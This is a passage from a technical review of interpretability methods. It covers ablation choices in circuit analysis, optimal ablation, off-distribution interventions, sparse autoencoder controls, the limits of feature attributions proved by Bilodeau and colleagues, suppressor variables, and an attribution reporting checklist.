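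The choice of output measure also mattered, because some heads lower the score of the right answer. If the corrupted prompt has already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a head can lower it by at most 0.03, so the head looks unimportant. Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They recommend using the logit difference and corrupting with real prompts instead of noise.

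Even with a real replacement prompt, the user must choose which word to change. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first two names found all three with almost every variant of the method. The two corruptions trace different information through the model.

### When the ablation changes a circuit's score

A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to its discoverers, performs a particular task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's result survives. They call this score faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this subject. For the name task the score is

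$$100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}.$$

Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit for this task, reported a score of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of mean activations, or ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's stated positions. Some combinations scored below 0% and others above 100%. The version closest to the original claim, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

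The order of averaging and dividing can change the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 7. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 200% and 78%, which average 139%. The second calculation is also unstable, because the denominator is close to zero when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely between ordinary prompts, so the circuit reproduced the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

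One test of whether either method is right uses a tiny transformer that runs a known program, which computes the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under that method. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another prompt preserves the positions, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study tested three automatic search algorithms that used replacements from other prompts, and they appeared to fail because it compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. All three could perfectly recover the circuit defined by replacements once they searched for connections.

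Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the name prompts, zero ablation suits a circuit that must include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one that need not include it. This view explains the toy model well, but it doesn't justify trying several methods and publishing the one with the score closest to 100%.

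### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement measures importance better than the rest. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the model needed, while spoofing feeds it false or contradictory information. Since only deletion tells us how much the model needs the component, they replace the activation with the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm on average:

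$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_a(X),\, M(X)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and the best constant does no more than that.

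Suppose an activation $a$ is 1 or −1 equally often. The table gives the average squared error after each replacement, for one model that outputs $a$ and another that outputs $a^2$.

| Output | Zero or mean | Random other prompt | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second model outputs 1 whatever the sign of $a$. Mean ablation still gives an error of 1, because it feeds in zero, a value that never occurs. In the first model, substituting a value from another prompt doubles the error, because that value has the wrong sign half of the time.

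Li and Janson find their constant by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. On the name task, this constant typically caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as random prompts. They attribute all of the excess damage from the other methods to spoofing, but this follows from their definitions. Better evidence comes from a comparison with hand-made prompts that change only the names and so should cause little confusion. The ranking of components by optimal ablation correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from these prompts, compared with 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

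They also used a learned constant to remove tokens. In GPT-2 XL, replacing the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" with this constant lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%. Noise lowered it only to 12.3%, probably because it left some of the subject readable. The constant also made the important layers easier to identify. Restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 43% of the lost probability, compared with 20% under noise.

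A trained constant also has drawbacks. If nine in ten answers in the dataset are "yes", the best constant may push the model towards "yes" and hide how much the component matters for the other answers. In a circuit test, each ablated component gets its own trained vector, so some of the circuit's success may come from that training. The name also covers more than one method. Li and Janson train the constant to reproduce the model's own predictions, whereas the benchmark *MIB* (2025) describes training it to lower the prediction error on the task data. The second target could make the ablated model better at the task than the original instead of making it behave like the original.

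### Activations the model never produces

All these replacements can put the model into states that it never reaches on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simple geometry. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, $1.41r$ from the center. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also reports that three common interventions on real language models all moved activations away from their natural range.

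This may do no harm. If the following layers ignore the direction in which an activation moved, the output is the same as if it had stayed in place. The move can also switch on a part of the network that is normally silent, as in this example from Grant and colleagues. An activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ feeds three units,

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

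and the network predicts class A if their sum is positive. To find out what separates the classes, a researcher adds the average difference between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations of class B.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
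| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both changed activations now count as class A, so the experiment seems to have found the right direction, but the first counts as class A through $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on. The last row, which follows from the same formulas, shows that in mean ablation a mean can be as unnatural as a zero, because the average of two ordinary class A activations doesn't count as class A.

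Grant and colleagues suggest moving changed activations back into the region that natural activations span. In this example, that moves both changed activations to the average in the last row, and the effect disappears. They conclude that the unnatural part of the change caused the effect, but the network fails on that average, so the example is less conclusive than they suggest.

Their other remedy adds a penalty while learning which directions to change, which pushes the altered activations toward natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the distance from natural activations without reducing the intervention's accuracy. On artificial data, it also made the learned directions work better on new classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a silent unit but can't rule it out. They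 advise researchers to report the distance and to repeat the intervention in different contexts, because a silent unit may affect the output only in some of them.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead attribute behaviour to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct each activation from a few latents, which are entries in a large dictionary. One language model generates a description of the text that activates each latent, and another uses that description to predict whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. Accurate predictions give a high interpretability score.

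Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the weight randomization test to this score. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on versions of the same models with random weights, and on a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. The control scored close to chance. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones.

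A network with random weights turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds only to "Tuesday". Such a latent is easy to describe even though the underlying model was never trained. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect of more abstract latents, but stayed low in random models.

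A high average score is therefore no evidence that the latents reflect anything the model learned. The study doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. They trained a new autoencoder for each network and compared average scores, so similar scores don't mean that the latents were the same. In the saliency tests, by contrast, the map itself stayed the same after randomization. The experiment also didn't test how ablating a latent changes the output, which is the evidence needed to support an attribution. The work has prompted further checks, such as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders with random baselines.

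### What to state with a token or component attribution

Sarpong and Commey leave the internal mechanisms of models largely outside their survey. Someone who reports an attribution to tokens or components should state at least the following:

1. The output, such as a logit difference between two named answers or the log probability of a fixed answer.
2. The unit, such as a token, a document, an attention head or a connection, and the token positions involved.
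3. The exact replacement. A mean needs its dataset, another prompt needs the rule for choosing it, and a trained constant needs its training target and data.
4. Whether the test removes a component from a working run or restores it to a corrupted one, and whether it ablates the circuit or everything else.
5. The number of prompts, the order of averaging and dividing, and the spread between prompts.
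6. How far the replaced activations lie from natural ones, compared with the distance between natural ones.
7. The result of a control, such as random components of the same number and size, or a randomized model if the claim is about something learned.

For the name task, a sufficient description might read: "We replaced the output of each attention head at the last token with its mean over 500 prompts containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two original names." A reader could repeat this test, and could also see that it would miss a head that only signals that some name comes next.

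## Deciding what conclusion an attribution supports

An analyst can state the baseline, the removal rule and every other choice, and still draw a conclusion that the attribution doesn't support. Consider a model with a single feature,

$$f(x) = 2x - x^2,$$

at $x = 1.5$ with baseline 0. The output is 0.75 at the input and 0 at the baseline. With one feature there is nothing to divide, so every complete method must give $x$ an attribution of +0.75. But the slope at 1.5 is $2 - 2 \times 1.5 = -1$, so raising $x$ lowers the output. At $x = 1.6$ it is 0.64.

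The attribution correctly describes the comparison with the baseline, but a user who wants to raise the output needs to know how the model responds to small changes from 1.5. The slope there is −1 whichever baseline is used, while the attribution changes with the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.75 |

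In the second row, a user could conclude that the model ignores $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in a published study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A Shapley value is an average, so a criterion that raises the result by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second also gets zero.

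### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

The one-feature example is a special case of a general theorem. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, for example whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the two behaviours on the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$, with the other features fixed. The user sees only the attribution and may use any rule, including a randomized one, to choose between them. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly picks $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly picks $g_1$. Each is the worst case over all models in the class that have that behaviour.

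The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function, value and baseline. For every such method and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

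The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values in an interval wider than the neighbourhood, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on the part of that interval outside the neighbourhood. A single training case there is enough. A single-point baseline must itself lie there.
2. The class of models is rich enough. It must include models that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the neighbourhood and any two-piece linear function outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this when $g_0$ and $g_1$ are piecewise linear too.

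Two models are enough to show why the theorem holds. The functions $2x - x^2$ and $0.5x$ both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 0.75 at $x = 1.5$, so both get an attribution of +0.75. Near 1.5, the first falls and the second rises. If a rule maps +0.75 to "falling" with probability $p$ and to "rising" otherwise, it is correct for the first model with probability $p$ and for the second with probability $1 - p$, so the two probabilities add up to 1 for any $p$.

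The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours by changing the model near the baseline and keeping it the same near the input. For example, the changed model can equal $2x - x^2$ for $x \ge 1$ and the straight line $c + (1 - c)x$ for $x < 1$, so that the two pieces meet at $x = 1$. The output at the baseline is then $c$, so the attribution at 1.5 is $0.75 - c$, which can take any value. With several features, the proof adds up one such function per feature. Each feature can then be treated separately by linearity, and completeness determines its attribution.

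The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and to Shapley values with marginal removal. It doesn't cover conditional removal, which isn't linear in this sense because a feature's attribution also depends on the functions of correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but haven't proved one. The theorem limits what a user can infer from a method that satisfies its two properties. Integrated Gradients satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties at once.

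### From the worst case to trained networks

One problematic pair of models is enough to prove a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce such models, so the result doesn't imply that attributions mislead users half of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, first in theory and then in experiments.

In their theoretical analysis, they considered the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. Their proof also requires the baseline average of $x$ to be zero. This condition is missing from the statement, which can fail without it. With $n = 2$, the signs differ in about 31% of models if the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 equally often, but in only about 2%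 with a single baseline of 0.8, because that baseline is close to the input.

The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in random seed and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. They set two tasks:

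- In the recourse task, the user must decide whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output. To find the true answer, they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in both directions, using 20 values, and compared the average outputs on the two sides.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user must decide whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. They counted it as sensitive if the output varied more over those 20 values than it did for 80% of a comparison set.

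The rule for recourse was to raise the feature if its attribution exceeded a threshold, and the rule for sensitivity used the attribution's absolute value. The experiments tested 40 thresholds to trace the whole trade-off. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but no better on many others. On images, all five methods were close to guessing.

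Part of the poor recourse result comes from the rule, though. Against the average customer in the first loan model, the attributions were (−4, −3) even though both slopes were positive, so this rule would give the wrong advice even for a linear model. A user who knows the baseline could divide each attribution by $x_j - x'_j$ to recover the slopes. The problem is smaller if the baseline is the minimum of each feature, because $x_j - x'_j$ is then almost never negative, which may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with a minimum baseline than with the mean. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use attributions this way, so the experiment fairly tests common practice but not the best possible use of attributions.

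The image results are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, while the SHAP software masked groups of pixels. Changing one pixel by 10% also has little effect on a network's output, and when the changes were very small, rounding left the recorded output unchanged. Some of the failures on images, including the gradient's, may be due to these small effects.

### Knowledge about the model that makes the inference safe

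Since the theorem depends on a rich class of models, knowing more about the model can restore the inference. A limit on how steep the model can be isn't enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' construction still works with such a limit. Other kinds of knowledge help:

- If the model is linear, dividing by $x_j - x'_j$ gives the exact slope for every feature that differs from its baseline value.
- If the output only ever rises or only ever falls with each feature, the same division gives the right direction. The slopes that Integrated Gradients averages then all have the same sign, and so do the changes that a single-baseline Shapley value averages.
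- If the baseline is close to the input, the attribution describes local behaviour. For $2x - x^2$ with baseline 1.4, the attribution is −0.09, and dividing by 0.1 gives −0.9, close to the true slope of −1.
- If the slope can't change by more than $K$ per unit of $x$, the gradient at the input is reliable for a known distance. A slope of −1 guarantees that lowering $x$ raises the output as long as the reduction is smaller than $2/K$. In the example $K$ is 2, so the guarantee ends at a reduction of 1, and at $x = 0.5$ the output is indeed back at 0.75.

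Without a limit such as $K$, the gradient has no guaranteed range either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects sensitivity perfectly for small enough changes, but how small they must be depends on the model. The functions 0 and $1000x^2$ both have zero slope at $x = 0$, yet changing $x$ by 0.1 raises the second by 10.

### Reading an attribution as a fact about the world

Even an attribution that describes the model's response perfectly can mislead a user who takes it as information about the world. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the risk of a disease depends only on the excess over normal, which is unrelated to age. The best model is

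$$f = \text{pressure} - 0.5 \cdot \text{age} - 100.$$

The model subtracts the part of a patient's blood pressure that age explains. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 155 gets a score of 20, because the normal pressure at that age is 135. Compared with the average patient, who is 50 and has a pressure of 125, the attributions are +30 for pressure and −10 for age. The −10 comes from the subtraction, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude that old age protects against the disease, or that the model is faulty because age has nothing to do with the disease.

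Age is a suppressor variable in this model. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. The feature $x_2$ in the model $x_1 - x_2$, from the section on deletion tests, is also a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the source of the blood pressure example, that users routinely assume a feature with a non-zero attribution is associated with the target. They list the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and both kinds of Shapley value among the methods for which this assumption fails.

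Conditional removal doesn't solve the problem, because age still gets credit, now with the opposite sign. If age and excess pressure are normally distributed with standard deviations of 10 years and 5 points, the conditional Shapley values are +17.5 for pressure and +2.5 for age. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a similar two-feature problem and showed that the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice that of the informative feature. Considering only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't prevent the mistake. A deletion test won't reveal it either, because the predictions do get worse without age.

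Whether the model "uses" age depends on what changes. If someone types a different age into the form and leaves the pressure alone, the score changes. But when a real patient grows ten years older, normal pressure rises by 5 points, the model subtracts 5 more, and the score stays the same. An audit can run into the same ambiguity. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may, as Haufe and colleagues point out, be using sex to predict performance or removing a sex-related difference from another measurement, and the attribution doesn't distinguish the two.

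The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models, is a simple check that uses the data as well as the model. It calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output over many cases. In the blood pressure example, the covariance is 25 for pressure and 0 for age. Wilming and colleagues confirmed that Pattern assigns exactly zero to the suppressor in their problem.

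However, a zero covariance doesn't prove that a feature is a suppressor. If the target is $x_1 x_2$ and each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Under Haufe and colleagues' criterion, neither could receive any credit. The criterion is sensible for the linear problems that Wilming and colleagues analysed, but too strict for a scientist looking for genes that matter only in combination.

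It is also unclear how common the problem is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and many other methods credited suppressors in simulations, but concluded that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommended simulating data that resemble the application and have a known answer.

Even without suppressors, an attribution gives no basis for choosing a treatment. A model can predict a disease from its symptoms, and relieving a symptom would then lower the predicted risk but leave the patient just as ill. Sarpong and Commey report that published studies have nevertheless described a feature's attribution as its importance for the underlying phenomenon. A researcher needs an experiment or a causal model of the features to support such a claim.

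### Asking the model directly

Users can often answer questions about the model itself without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that decide it. For $2x - x^2$, running the model at 1.5 and 1.6 is enough to show that a small increase from $x = 1.5$ lowers the output. The table shows how much computation some typical questions take.

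| Question | Inputs to run | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Would 5,000 dollars more income raise this applicant's score? | The application with the old and the new income | 2 |
| In which direction should each of ten features move? | 20 values of each feature, with the others fixed | 200 |
| Does a watermark affect the diagnosis? | 1,000 scans with and without it | 2,000 |
| Does any joint change of ten features matter? | Three values of each feature, in all combinations | 59,049 |

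Querying a model directly doesn't necessarily take more computation than an attribution. In their tabular experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP with 500 feature subsets and 100 background cases, or about 50,000 model runs per input. Integrated Gradients took much less computation, with 20 gradient evaluations.

The last row of the table is based on a hard case from Bilodeau and colleagues. Ten pixels can each rise by up to 5%, the output never changes by more than the largest pixel change, and the user wants to detect any combination that raises the output by 1%. They suggest trying random combinations and calculate that about 20,000 runs would find such an effect with a probability of over 90%. This number is too low if the effect occurs only when all ten pixels are near their upper limit, because the formula also counts combinations beyond that limit. Random search would then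 need about 22 million runs. A grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel is certain to find the effect in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs.

Three runs would be enough for one pixel. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no querying strategy avoids this in the worst case. With thousands of features, the user can't try every combination, but an attribution may still help them choose which features to test first. Testing some randomly chosen features as well is worthwhile because it shows how often the attribution misses one that matters.

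Direct queries can be unrealistic too, but the user has chosen each input and can inspect it.

### A reporting list

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who publishes an attribution. They fill in all ten for a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, but they don't state what question the attribution was meant to answer or what anyone should conclude from it. The list below condenses their items and adds the question and the conclusion. Its example is the refused loan applicant from the section on baselines, who has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.4.

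| Item | Entry for the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did she score 0.80 rather than the 0.90 needed for approval? |
| Model and output | $0.02 \cdot \text{income} - 0.5 \cdot \text{debt ratio}$; the score itself |
| Features and display | Income in thousands of dollars, and debt ratio; signed values, not rescaled |
| Baseline | 100 past applicants who scored about 0.90, with an average income of 55 and an average debt ratio of 0.4 |
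| Removal rule | Marginal |
| Subsets and sampling error | All four subsets of the two features; a new sample of 100 applicants typically changes each attribution by about 0.01 |
| Result and guarantees | Income −0.10, debt ratio 0; complete, since $-0.10 = 0.80 - 0.90$ |
| Tests | Randomization test unnecessary, because the attributions follow directly from the two coefficients; replacing her income with 55 raises the score to 0.90 |
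| Known weaknesses | Borderline applicants with higher incomes also have higher debt ratios, so conditional removal would give about −0.05 to each feature |
| Conclusion | With her present debt ratio, the model would approve her at an income of 55, as a direct run confirms. This is no evidence that a higher income would make her more likely to repay. |
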